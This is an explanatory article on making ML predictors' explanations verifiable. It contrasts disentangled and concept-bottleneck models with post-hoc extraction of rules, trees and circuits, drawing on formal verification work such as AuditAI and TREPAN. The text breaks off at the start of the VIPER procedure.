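# Disentangled representations and post-hoc symbolic extraction as routes to verifiable explanations of predictors

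## What an explanation claims about a predictor and how the claim can be checked

Disentangled representations and post-hoc symbolic extraction are two ways of explaining a predictor in terms that a person can name and check. A predictor is a trained machine-learning model that maps an input, such as an image, to an output, such as a label, a score or a probability. With disentanglement, developers train the predictor so that its internal variables represent separate, nameable properties of the input. With extraction, they train the predictor without this constraint and then derive concepts, rules or programs from it.

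Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that a list of all a network's parameters and operations describes it completely. Such a list would be too long for anyone to use. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations per image. A usable explanation therefore leaves out almost everything, and someone has to check that what remains is true of the predictor. Gilpin and colleagues add that human judges favour simple descriptions, so a developer who relies on the judges' approval may build a system that is persuasive rather than transparent.

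### A classifier of coloured shapes

Suppose a predictor receives pictures that each show one coloured shape on a black background, and marks some of them positive. Shape, colour, size and position determine each picture. They are its factors of variation, which are properties of the world that help determine the input and can change independently. The people who labelled the training pictures followed the rule that triangles are positive. By accident, every triangle in the training set is red, and no other shape is.

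The encoder is the part of the predictor that turns the pixels into internal variables, and those variables are the representation. A representation is disentangled if each variable carries information about at most one factor. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define this through interventions. If we hold the shape fixed and force the colour, size and position to change, the variable for shape must not change. The factors may still be correlated, as "red" and "triangle" are here. A common cause, such as how someone collected the pictures, can link two properties that can still vary separately.

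A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, and that serves as a unit of explanation. Concepts and factors often coincide, but not always. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a colour-blind observer cannot tell apart some wavelengths of light that helped to cause the picture. A symbol is any discrete, named element that explicit rules can combine with others. For example, the rule "if red and triangle, then positive" is a small piece of symbolic explanation.

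Many explanation methods don't use concepts. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. For a positive picture, it would highlight the triangle, showing where the relevant evidence is but not which property of the triangle mattered. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red sports car. The same highlighted pixels are consistent with predictors that respond to "car", "red" or "sporty", and those predictors would not all give the same output for a red fire engine.

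*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduces CLEVR-Hans, a dataset in which this ambiguity does measurable harm. Each picture shows several rendered objects, and one class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures, but its colour varies at random in the test pictures. On the three-class version, a standard image network scored 99.55% on the validation pictures and 70.34% on the test pictures. The researchers then trained the network to concentrate its heatmaps on the right objects. This improved the heatmaps but raised test accuracy only to 70.77%, because a cube and its greyness occupy the same pixels and correcting the heatmaps could not separate them.

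The researchers also trained a model that first converts each scene into a table of objects and their attributes. It too picked up the accidental cues, scoring 98.55% on validation and 81.71% on test. But its explanations were in terms of attributes, so a person could see that greyness mattered and object. When the researchers supplied the true class rules as feedback on those explanations, test accuracy rose to 91.31%.

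### Two routes to an explanation in concepts

Marconato and colleagues draw the two routes as causal graphs. Both graphs begin with the factors causing the picture and the encoder turning the picture into a representation, M.

On the built-in route, the developers constrain some of the variables in M to be interpretable, and the predictor computes its output from those alone, most often as a weighted sum. Any remaining variables serve other purposes, such as reconstructing the picture. Each prediction comes with an explanation that lists each concept's value and weight. For a red triangle, it might give "triangle" a value of 1 and a weight of 4, and "red" a value of 1 and a weight of 0. A reader can work out from that list what the predictor should do with a blue triangle. The concept bottleneck model, a well-known design of this kind, predicts named concepts and computes its output from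 them.

On the post-hoc route, the predictor computes its output directly from M, and the variables in M need not mean anything to a person. A separate explainer maps M to a set of extracted concepts and then estimates how much each contributed to the output. Some explainers learn the concepts from labelled examples, while others identify recurring components in the network's activations, the numerical values of its internal units. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the activations as a sum of a few learned features. Extraction can also bypass M and produce a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the predictor's outputs.

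The graphs differ only in that the built-in route has an arrow from the concepts to the output. Removing the post-hoc explainer would not change the predictor's answers, so the extracted concepts and M may hold different information, and the explanation may misdescribe how the predictor reached its output. The built-in route avoids this problem in its last step, where the weights are the computation. But its encoder is still an ordinary neural network, and nothing in the graph guarantees that the variable labelled "triangle" responds to triangles.

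### What "verifiable" runs together

Anyone who calls an explanation verifiable commits to answering at least three questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

Concept alignment is the question of whether a symbol represents the concept it is named after. In the shapes example, a variable trained on correct labels for "triangle" could respond to red instead, because the two coincide in every training picture. Marconato and colleagues describe a subtler failure in an encoder trained with full labels for the shape and size of small white figures. A classifier given only the encoder's shape and size variables could predict better than chance a label that depended only on the figure's position.

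An explanation is usually called faithful if it describes the predictor's own computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the term. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's at each layer. For example, suppose a predictor detects triangles, and a surrogate tree that only tests whether the shape is red agrees with it on every training picture. The tree is behaviourally faithful on those pictures but wrong about how the predictor works.

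Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, so a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it specifies those inputs. Many explanations don't specify them clearly. LIME, a widely used method, probes the predictor on altered copies of one input and fits a weighted sum to the results, but it leaves unclear how far from that input the sum still applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presents explanations as rules whose conditions specify where they apply. Each rule has a coverage, which is the share of inputs that meet its conditions. Two rules covered 65% of the input space for one predictor and 81% for another, with high precision, and did not apply to the remaining inputs.

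An explanation can name a concept correctly and still be wrong about how the predictor computes its output, or the reverse. For example, a concept detector may recognise triangles perfectly inside a predictor whose output depends on colour. A bottleneck variable called "triangle" may instead respond to red, so that the weights correctly show which variable drives the output but the label is misleading. Both faults can go unnoticed if the triangles in the training pictures are always red and the other shapes never are, but a single blue triangle could expose them.

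### Agreement, intervention and proof

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims about the insides of models. The lowest rung covers association (do A and B go together?), the next covers intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top covers counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. The researchers annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They inferred what each claim asserted from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure reflects loose wording and does not mean that half the findings are false.

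In practice, the grades of evidence for an explanation are agreement with the predictor on sampled inputs, the effects of interventions, and proof over a whole set of inputs. Proof widens the range of cases a claim covers, whether the claim concerns ordinary outputs or the results of interventions, so it is not a further rung of Pearl's ladder.

Agreement is the easiest evidence to collect. An investigator runs the predictor on a sample of inputs and counts how often the explanation matches. The match may be between outputs, as with a surrogate, or between an internal variable and a property. Investigators usually test the second kind with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the representation. A large random sample gives a good estimate of the average rate of agreement on inputs of the same kind. It does not rule out rare exceptions, and it cannot separate properties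 that always occur together in the sample. If colour always predicts shape in the training set, a probe for "triangle" would score perfectly on a representation that encodes only colour, as long as the test pictures come from the same source. Even a probe that has found the right property shows only that the representation contains the information, not that the predictor uses it.

Interventions test whether a feature of the input or a variable inside the predictor affects the output. An investigator can recolour a triangle without changing the rest of the picture, or overwrite an internal variable and let the computation continue, then check whether the output changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on earlier work by Harding, include such tests in their definition of representing a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must harm the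 model's performance, and inserting it when the input lacks the property must make the model more likely to treat the input as having it.

An intervention supports a narrower claim than people often make from it. Overwriting a component may shift the output on average over the inputs tested. Joshi and colleagues note that this leaves open whether the component is necessary, since another pathway may produce the same effect, and whether the effect holds on new kinds of input. In their example, researchers induce a language model to refuse requests by editing its activations. This shows that editing there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researchers have found "the" refusal mechanism.

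An explanation is harder to check when it is a whole algorithm. In the standard swap test, the investigator runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the state it had on a second input, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap. This requires an alignment map, which assigns parts of the network's state to variables of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. On a task that asks a language model to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, their maps passed the swap test 100% of the time on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Requiring the map to be linear avoids this problem, but the test then assumes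 that networks encode information linearly. A high score on the swap test therefore means little unless we know how complex the map was allowed to be.

Proof replaces the sample with a set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the general problem. A verifier receives a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of an unwanted output. It answers "No" if some input meets the condition and yields the unwanted output, and "Yes" if no such input exists. They apply this to circuits, subsets of a network's components that supposedly produce a given behaviour. With f_G for the full network, f_C for the circuit with every other component held constant, and Z for a continuous region of inputs, the claim to prove is

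‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is the largest disagreement allowed. In their experiments on image classifiers, even minute changes to the input broke the match between the network and circuits that other methods had selected by sampling.

Rule explanations also often fail when checked this way. An anchor is a rule listing feature values that are supposed to fix the prediction, whatever the other features are. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) treats this as a condition over all inputs, and an explanation that meets it is called sufficient. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports such checks on five datasets. The share of anchors with at least one counterexample was 80.5% on the census dataset "adult", 99.4% on "recidivism" and 3.0% on "lending". For LIME's explanations, read as lists of decisive features, the shares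 were 61.3%, 94.1% and 24.0%. Anchors are found by sampling, and a rule that holds for 95% of samples still fails the check if it has a single counterexample, so these results do not show that the rules are usually wrong.

Some of those counterexamples could never occur, because they combine feature values that no real case has, such as an age of six and a doctorate. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), the check excludes inputs that contradict background knowledge extracted from the data. This removes some of the counterexamples, although on most datasets the sampled explanations are still not fully correct. Whether an explanation passes therefore depends on which inputs the check covers, and for images the right set is hard to define. No simple formula in pixels picks out "every picture of a triangle". A verifier can handle all pictures within a small distance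 of a given one, but for a red triangle these include slightly altered red triangles and no blue ones, so a proof over them would not show whether colour or shape decides the output.

A proof of equal outputs does not identify the computation either, even when it covers every possible input. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that illustrates this, which takes two binary inputs and combines six components by exclusive-or. Exclusive-or returns 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1. The network's output always equals the second input. One component copies the second input, so it reproduces the output alone. Two others compute the first input and the exclusive-or of both inputs. Combining these two also reproduces the output, because the first input cancels out. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs but describe different calculations.

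## The case for training the predictor on disentangled factors

The toy network with two matching circuits is a problem for anyone who has to infer which computation a finished network performs. Advocates of built-in explanations want to avoid having to make that inference. If a predictor computes its output from a few named variables using a short, readable formula, the formula explains that step, and nobody has to rule out a rival explanation of it.

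### Rudin's argument

The best-known version of this argument concerns high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical care. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to training an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the first everywhere, the first would be redundant; otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases. A second model that agrees with the first in 90% of cases misdescribes one case in ten, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is among them.

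A surrogate model can closely match a predictor's outputs while relying on different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that doesn't take race as an input. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and she thinks it entirely possible that it does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Nobody outside the company can check this by reading the formula, because it is secret.

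Rudin's alternative is to restrict the form of the model before training. An algorithm called CORELS produced three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes and predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 inputs. Having fewer inputs also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the 130-item forms will contain a mistake. A judge could also see what the rules leave out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

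Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project she worked on to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black-box model.

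That is one researcher's experience, mostly with tables whose columns already have names such as "age". Images have no such columns. Rudin holds that some forms of interpretability can also be built into computer vision models without losing accuracy, but someone first has to turn the pixels into variables like "triangle" and "red". Disentanglement attempts to learn these variables.

### Learning one variable per factor

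The idea of holding one factor still and changing the rest can be made exact. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the factors and M₁, …, Mₖ the variables of the representation. In Pearl's notation, do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ) means that someone forces factor Gᵢ to take the value gᵢ, whatever would normally have caused it. Marconato and colleagues build on a measure by Suter and colleagues that compares two distributions of a variable Mⱼ:

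d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ, G₋ᵢ ← g₋ᵢ)) )

The first distribution results from forcing only Gᵢ to a value while the other factors vary as usual. The second results from also forcing the other factors, written G₋ᵢ, to chosen values. The function d measures how far apart the two distributions are. To score a factor against a variable, we take the largest d over all choices of g₋ᵢ, then average over the values of gᵢ. The representation is disentangled if every variable has some factor with a score of zero, which means that once that factor is fixed, changing the others doesn't affect the variable.

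Suppose that half of all pictures show triangles and half are red, and that a variable equals 0.8 for a triangle and 0 for any other shape, plus 0.2 if the shape is red. If we force the shape to be a triangle, the variable averages 0.9. If we force the colour as well, it becomes 1.0 for red and 0.8 for anything else. If we score each factor by how much the average changes when we also force the other factor, shape scores 0.1 and colour scores 0.4. Neither score is zero, so the variable mixes the two factors, even though a threshold at 0.5 would recover the shape every time. Computing these scores requires knowing the factors and being able to set them independently, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with photographs.

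Most methods for learning such variables start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. For each variable, the encoder gives a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The training procedure draws a value at random from that range, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from the drawn values. With x for the picture and z for those values, training maximises the average of

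log p(x | z) − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. In the second term, q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder assigns to this picture, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution called the prior. The prior is usually a set of independent bell curves, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. The ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the beta-VAE sets β higher.

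The second term penalises variables for carrying information about the picture. For a variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A variable that does not depend on the picture keeps a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its divergence is zero. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a divergence of 3.8, which becomes a penalty of 15.2 when β is 4. Training will keep that variable informative only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty. Two variables that carry the same information are both penalised, which favours representations without duplicates. The hope is that the variables that remain informative will match the factors.

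Nothing in the objective guarantees that they will. A pair of variables that each blend hue and size may rebuild the pictures just as well, at the same cost. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, cite a proof that unlabelled data alone cannot secure disentanglement, but note that labels for the factors can, even on a small percentage of the examples. The labels enter the objective as an extra penalty. For a yes-or-no factor with label g, the penalty is

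−g ln s(z) − (1 − g) ln(1 − s(z)),

where s squashes the variable z into the range from 0 to 1. If the shape is red (g = 1) and the variable stands at −1, the penalty is 1.31. At 3 it falls to 0.05. This ties one particular variable to redness, a choice that the reconstruction term leaves open.

Pairs of pictures can partly replace labels for the factors. If two pictures show the same scene before and after one factor changes, the developers can require the encoder to give both pictures the same values on all variables but one. Nobody has to name the factor, though someone must know or arrange that only one has changed.

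### Whether people understand the result

Disentanglement scores compare variables with factors, so they don't measure whether people find the variables easier to understand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with people in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Each participant sees two pictures produced by a decoder and adjusts a control for each variable until the first picture is close enough to the second. People who understand what each control does should succeed more often and make fewer unnecessary moves.

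The researchers used small white shapes with five known factors, and curves that each combined a straight line with a sine wave. They compared decoders whose controls were the true factors with ordinary autoencoders, which lack the KL term and are reputed to learn tangled variables. The task distinguished the two kinds of model in both large online experiments and small think-aloud sessions, and did so much more reliably than a simpler quiz in which people guessed the value of one hidden variable. For handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown, the results suggest that methods that disentangle synthetic data better also produce variables that people understand better.

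This is good evidence that people can learn what disentangled variables do. But the clearest contrast, between the true factors and a plain autoencoder, is also the most extreme one available. And the participants were learning to control a picture generator. An explanation of a predictor is meant to help people judge why a classifier made a decision, which no participant had to do.

### A concept bottleneck in numbers

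A concept bottleneck model doesn't need a decoder. Its training data consist of pictures with a label for the output and a label for every concept. Developers can train the encoder and the top layer, which turns the concepts into the output, one after the other or together. For each class y, the top layer computes a score

s_y = Σⱼ w_yj zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the predicted value of concept j and w_yj is its weight for that class. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and the probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

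In the shapes example, let the concepts be "triangle", "red" and "large", each with a value between 0 and 1, and let the learned score be

s = 4 · triangle + 1 · red + 0.5 · large − 2.

The model receives a small blue triangle. Its encoder has only ever seen red triangles, so it gives "triangle" a value of just 0.3.

| | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
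| Triangle | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Red | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Large | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Constant | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Score | | | −0.75 | 2.05 |
| Probability of "positive" | | | 0.32 | 0.89 |

These weights and values show that the mistake is in the encoder, since the top layer would have given the right answer if the concepts had been right. A person who can see the triangle can set its value to 1, and the top layer then changes its output to positive.

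Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call this a ground-truth intervention, because the person replaces a prediction with the true value. They distinguish it from a do-intervention, which sets a concept to a chosen constant to measure its effect. Here, changing "red" from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 to the score of any picture. The labellers' rule doesn't involve colour, so that weight is a fault, and a developer can set it to zero. This correction applies to every later prediction, whereas correcting "triangle" repairs only one.

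Labels for the concepts are not enough to stop the variables from carrying additional information, the problem known as leakage. GlanceNets address it by joining the bottleneck to a VAE. The encoder produces two groups of variables. The concepts, z_J, go to the classifier and the decoder, and a group of opaque variables goes to the decoder alone. The opaque group accommodates factors that the decoder needs but that people have no name for. The classifier is again a linear layer followed by softmax. Training maximises

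log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_J) − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y) ) − γ · Ω(z, g),

where the terms reward, in order, a good reconstruction, a correct label, closeness to the prior, and agreement with the concept labels. Ω is the penalty from the redness example, summed over the concepts, and γ sets its strength. The concept labels can come from a separate dataset. Unlike in the beta-VAE, the prior p(z | y) depends on the class, so each class has its own bell curve, and the centre of that curve serves as the class's prototype.

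A GlanceNet rejects a picture as unfamiliar if its representation lies too far from the prototypes or if the decoder reconstructs it too poorly, with both thresholds estimated from the training data. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the two tests with a model trained only on the digits 4 and 5. It rejects a 3 because the representation is too distant, and an 8 because the reconstruction is too poor. They report that GlanceNets are as accurate as existing concept-based models and that their variables match the true factors more closely. Rejection also matters for verification, because a statement about "red" applies only to the kinds of picture from which the encoder learned to represent red, and the rejection step is meant to check whether a new picture is one of them.

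### Specifications written over factors

Specifications about shape or colour are hard to write in terms of pixels. When each factor has its own variable, the requirement that "the output does not change with hue" becomes a constraint on the top layer, which must assign the same class to any two settings of the variables that differ only in hue.

The bottleneck above has a similar property for redness. If each concept is either 0 or 1, there are eight combinations to check. The score is at least 2 when "triangle" is 1 and at most −0.5 when it is 0. This proves that the class depends on "triangle" alone, despite the weight on "red". The result does not extend to intermediate values. If "triangle" is 0.4, a small shape scores −0.4 when "red" is 0 and 0.6 when "red" is 1, so the class changes. A specification over factors therefore has to state which values it covers.

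Barbiero and colleagues give a general form of this argument. They define a predictor as interpretable to a user if the user, after translating the inputs into familiar terms, always reaches the same result as the predictor. Checking this for every possible image is infeasible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. If the output depends on the image only through K yes-or-no concepts, there are 2ᴷ cases to check, each covering every image with the same concept values. Barbiero and colleagues prove that such a shorter check is possible exactly when a smaller set of concepts keeps the information the task needs and those concepts translate soundly into the user's. Checking the cases tests neither condition, so it can't reveal a mislabelled concept.

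In some newer designs, the weights change from picture to picture. These designs can express more than a single fixed formula, but nobody knows in advance which weights an unseen picture will produce. One proposed remedy is a fixed memory of weight sets, from which the model selects one for each picture. A verifier can then examine every set before deployment.

Researchers used factors to steer predictors before they used them in proofs. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) created images of white squares. In the training images, small squares always had dark backgrounds and large squares had light ones. An ordinary network used both cues and scored about 75% on each of two test sets where only one of the cues predicted the label. Ross then used labels to train an encoder to represent size and background colour as separate variables. He trained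 two classifiers together on these variables, with a penalty for relying on the same ones. Each classifier scored almost perfectly on one test set and no better than chance on the other. Ross thought it would have been very difficult to produce this pair with penalties on the pixels alone.

### AuditAI

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AuditAI, a procedure for proving properties of this kind. An auditor writes a unit test, for example that an eyeglasses classifier must give the same answer when the face turns by up to 30 degrees. The classifier shares its encoder with a generative model, which produces pictures, so both work from the same internal code. Some parts of the code correspond to pose and others to expression. The test starts from the code of a given picture and lets the pose part vary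 by up to ε.

The auditor then has to prove that the answer is the same for every code in that range. Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, layer by layer, then compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible score of any other. If the first is higher, no code in the range can change the answer. In the shapes example, let "triangle" lie between 0.9 and 1 while "red" and "large" take any value from 0 to 1. The score then lies between 1.6 and 3.5, so the output is positive throughout.

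In a deep network the bounds can become too loose to prove anything. AuditAI therefore uses a tighter variant of the method and trains the classifier to have verifiable outputs, which is called certified training. The loss has separate terms for ordinary accuracy, the worst case over the permitted range, and the quality of the generative model. The shared encoder helps here too, because the bounds only have to pass through the layers after the code, not through a generator that expands the code into thousands of pixels.

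The results depend strongly on the size of the range. For the eyeglasses classifier, the share of test pictures without a guarantee of the right answer was 1% when pose varied by ε = 0.5, 20% at ε = 1.0 and 48% at ε = 2.0. In a test of detecting vegetation in pictures of towers, where brightness varied, the shares were 1%, 18% and 49%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the share was 20% at the smallest range and 89% at a range four times as large. However, the ImageNet tests varied the code among pictures of the same class rather than varying a named factor, so they only loosely match the semantic specifications in the paper's title.

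The researchers also compared AuditAI with certified training on pixels. When each method failed to give a guarantee for half of the ImageNet pictures, AuditAI's guarantees covered changes that were 17% larger on average, measured by distance in pixel space. The paper's headline figure is less certain, because it is 25% larger variations at a verified accuracy of 88% in the introduction but 20% at a verified error of 88% in the results section.

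Each guarantee is relative to the learned encoder. The proof covers every picture whose code falls in the permitted range, but it can't establish that those pictures are the same face at different angles. Two further experiments bear on this gap:

- The researchers changed the brightness of pictures directly in the pixels. Of 1,000 pictures that AuditAI had certified at ε = 0.5, they counted 96 as open to attack. They counted with a bounding method that can fail to certify a picture even when no attack exists, so the true number may be lower.
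- People tried to tell generated chest X-rays from real ones. They did little better than chance up to ε = 1.0 but were right more than 70% of the time from ε = 4.0. The researchers concluded that auditors should not report guarantees for the unrealistic ranges.

AuditAI's specification sheet, which describes when users may rely on the model, weakens the guarantee further. Each proof covers the surroundings of one known picture. The sheet combines the ranges from these proofs into one, using their means and standard deviations, and users check whether a new picture's code falls inside it. Because the combined range is only a statistical summary of the proofs, passing this check does not prove the guarantee for the new picture.

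### Generate and Verify

An earlier method works in the opposite direction, from named factors to pictures. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, studied a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking using a camera picture. The factors are the distance d and the angle θ between the car and the line. From 10,000 simulated pictures with known distances and angles, the researchers trained a decoder, G, that draws the picture for any pair of values. They joined it to the estimating network, P, and wrote the specification

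|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres for every (d, θ) in a given region.

They divided the space of distances and angles into 400 cells and gave each to an automated solver. It proved the specification for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no conclusion on 126. This took about 208 hours, although the pictures had only 16 by 16 pixels. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see where the failures occur. The failures were close to the line at negative angles and about three metres away at positive ones.

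A second experiment added gaps of varying width to the line. A variant of the VAE learned an extra variable to represent the gaps without using labels for them. Even with a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres, the solver proved only 37% of the 242 cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

Serrano and colleagues describe their guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". The decoder's images scored 0.823 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulator itself was a simplified world with a single lane. The proofs do not cover a shadow across a real road, because it corresponds to no distance or angle.

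In these experiments, the researchers trained an ordinary estimating network separately from the decoder. A specification over factors therefore doesn't require a predictor trained on them, because a decoder with separate, named inputs can supply the factors from outside. Building them into the predictor reduces the computation needed for the proof. AuditAI's proof has to cover only the layers after the shared code, whereas the proof in Generate and Verify has to cover every layer of the decoder and the predictor together.

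## The case for extracting symbols from a trained predictor

The estimating network in Generate and Verify had no named internal factors, but the solver could still prove statements about it in terms of distance and angle. Post-hoc extraction likewise lets developers train the predictor in whatever way makes it most accurate. Because extraction starts after training, it also works on predictors already in use, whose owners may be unable or unwilling to retrain them.

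Supporters of extraction also have an answer to Rudin's objection that a second model is redundant if it matches the first: they consider the network the redundant one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) draws on earlier research suggesting that deep networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a small decision tree may be able to do the same job, even though the usual algorithms fail to find it from the data alone. A trained network can guide the search for that tree. Developers can then deploy the tree instead of the network, and people can read and run it and check it with existing software.

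### Six families of methods

Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine deep learning with symbolic explanation. They count a procedure as extraction if it leaves the trained network unchanged and returns a symbolic object that approximates the network's predictions on a target distribution of inputs. The object must also have an explicit meaning that people can interpret. Their six families of extraction procedures differ in the kind of object they return.

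| Family | What it returns | A common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | If-then statements, such as "if red and triangle, then positive" | Short rule sets miss unusual cases, and long ones are unreadable |
| Decision trees | A sequence of tests that ends in a prediction | Trees grow large when they have to match the network closely |
| Programs and logic | Logical clauses, state machines or code | Searching through possible programs takes a lot of computation |
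| Knowledge graphs | Links between the prediction and named concepts in a database | The explanation cannot cover anything missing from the database |
| Fuzzy rules | Rules with degrees, such as "if fairly large" | The number of rules can grow quickly |
| Natural language | Written reasons | A plausible reason may not reflect the network's mechanism |

A symbolic form does not guarantee that people will understand the result. Stan and colleagues note that understanding also depends on the result's size, the names it uses and how it is presented.

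Extraction accounts for 79 of the 273 studies. Another 71 used symbolic knowledge to guide training, and 123 built symbolic reasoning into the predictor. The last two groups have grown faster since 2020, while extraction has levelled off. These are counts of papers in selected journals and conferences, so they reflect research effort rather than how well each approach works. The review still recommends extraction to organisations that must explain decisions without retraining the model, but notes that they may have to repeat the extraction when the inputs change.

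### TREPAN

Rule extraction is much older than the studies in the review. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) derived if-then rules by tracking ranges of values through a network. The method could verify that a proposed rule was consistent with the network, but it gave no way to find a concise set of rules.

At about the same time, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying the network. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms divide the training examples into smaller groups at every test, so they choose the tests near the bottom using very few examples. To avoid this, TREPAN creates new inputs at each point in the tree that satisfy all the tests leading there, labels them using the network, and considers at least 1,000 examples before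 choosing the next test.

TREPAN creates each input by drawing a value for every feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data. This would help with the coloured shapes if shape and colour were already columns in a table. TREPAN would generate blue triangles, which the training data lack, and the network's labels for them would show whether it relies on shape or colour. But drawing the features separately also produces combinations that could never occur, such as the six-year-old with a doctorate, and the tree may include tests that matter only for those combinations.

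TREPAN first expands the parts of the tree where it could gain the most agreement with the network. It gives each node n the priority

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. If 40% of inputs reach a node with 90% agreement, its priority is 0.04. A node with 10% of inputs and 50% agreement has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

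The tests in a TREPAN tree can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". For example, "at least two of a, b and c" replaces the longer "a and b, or a and c, or b and c". A branch stops growing when it is very likely that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class. In the experiments, Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 tests. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from data.

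| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that a network can help find a good tree. The extracted trees were also smaller. On the protein-coding data they averaged 10 tests, against 155 for C4.5, although each test was more complicated. However, the trees disagreed with their networks on 4% to 14% of test cases, and the networks had only one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

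TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it places no requirements on the network's architecture or training. Rules and trees are still the most common form of explanation in the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed. They report problems with newer tree extraction methods, including instability, where small changes in the data or thresholds can produce a different tree.

### Verifying an extracted control policy

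A policy is a predictor that maps the state of a system to an action, such as moving a paddle to the left. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to turn a policy network into a decision tree that is small enough to verify. It works in rounds:

1. The current policy runs in the environment, and VIPER records the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
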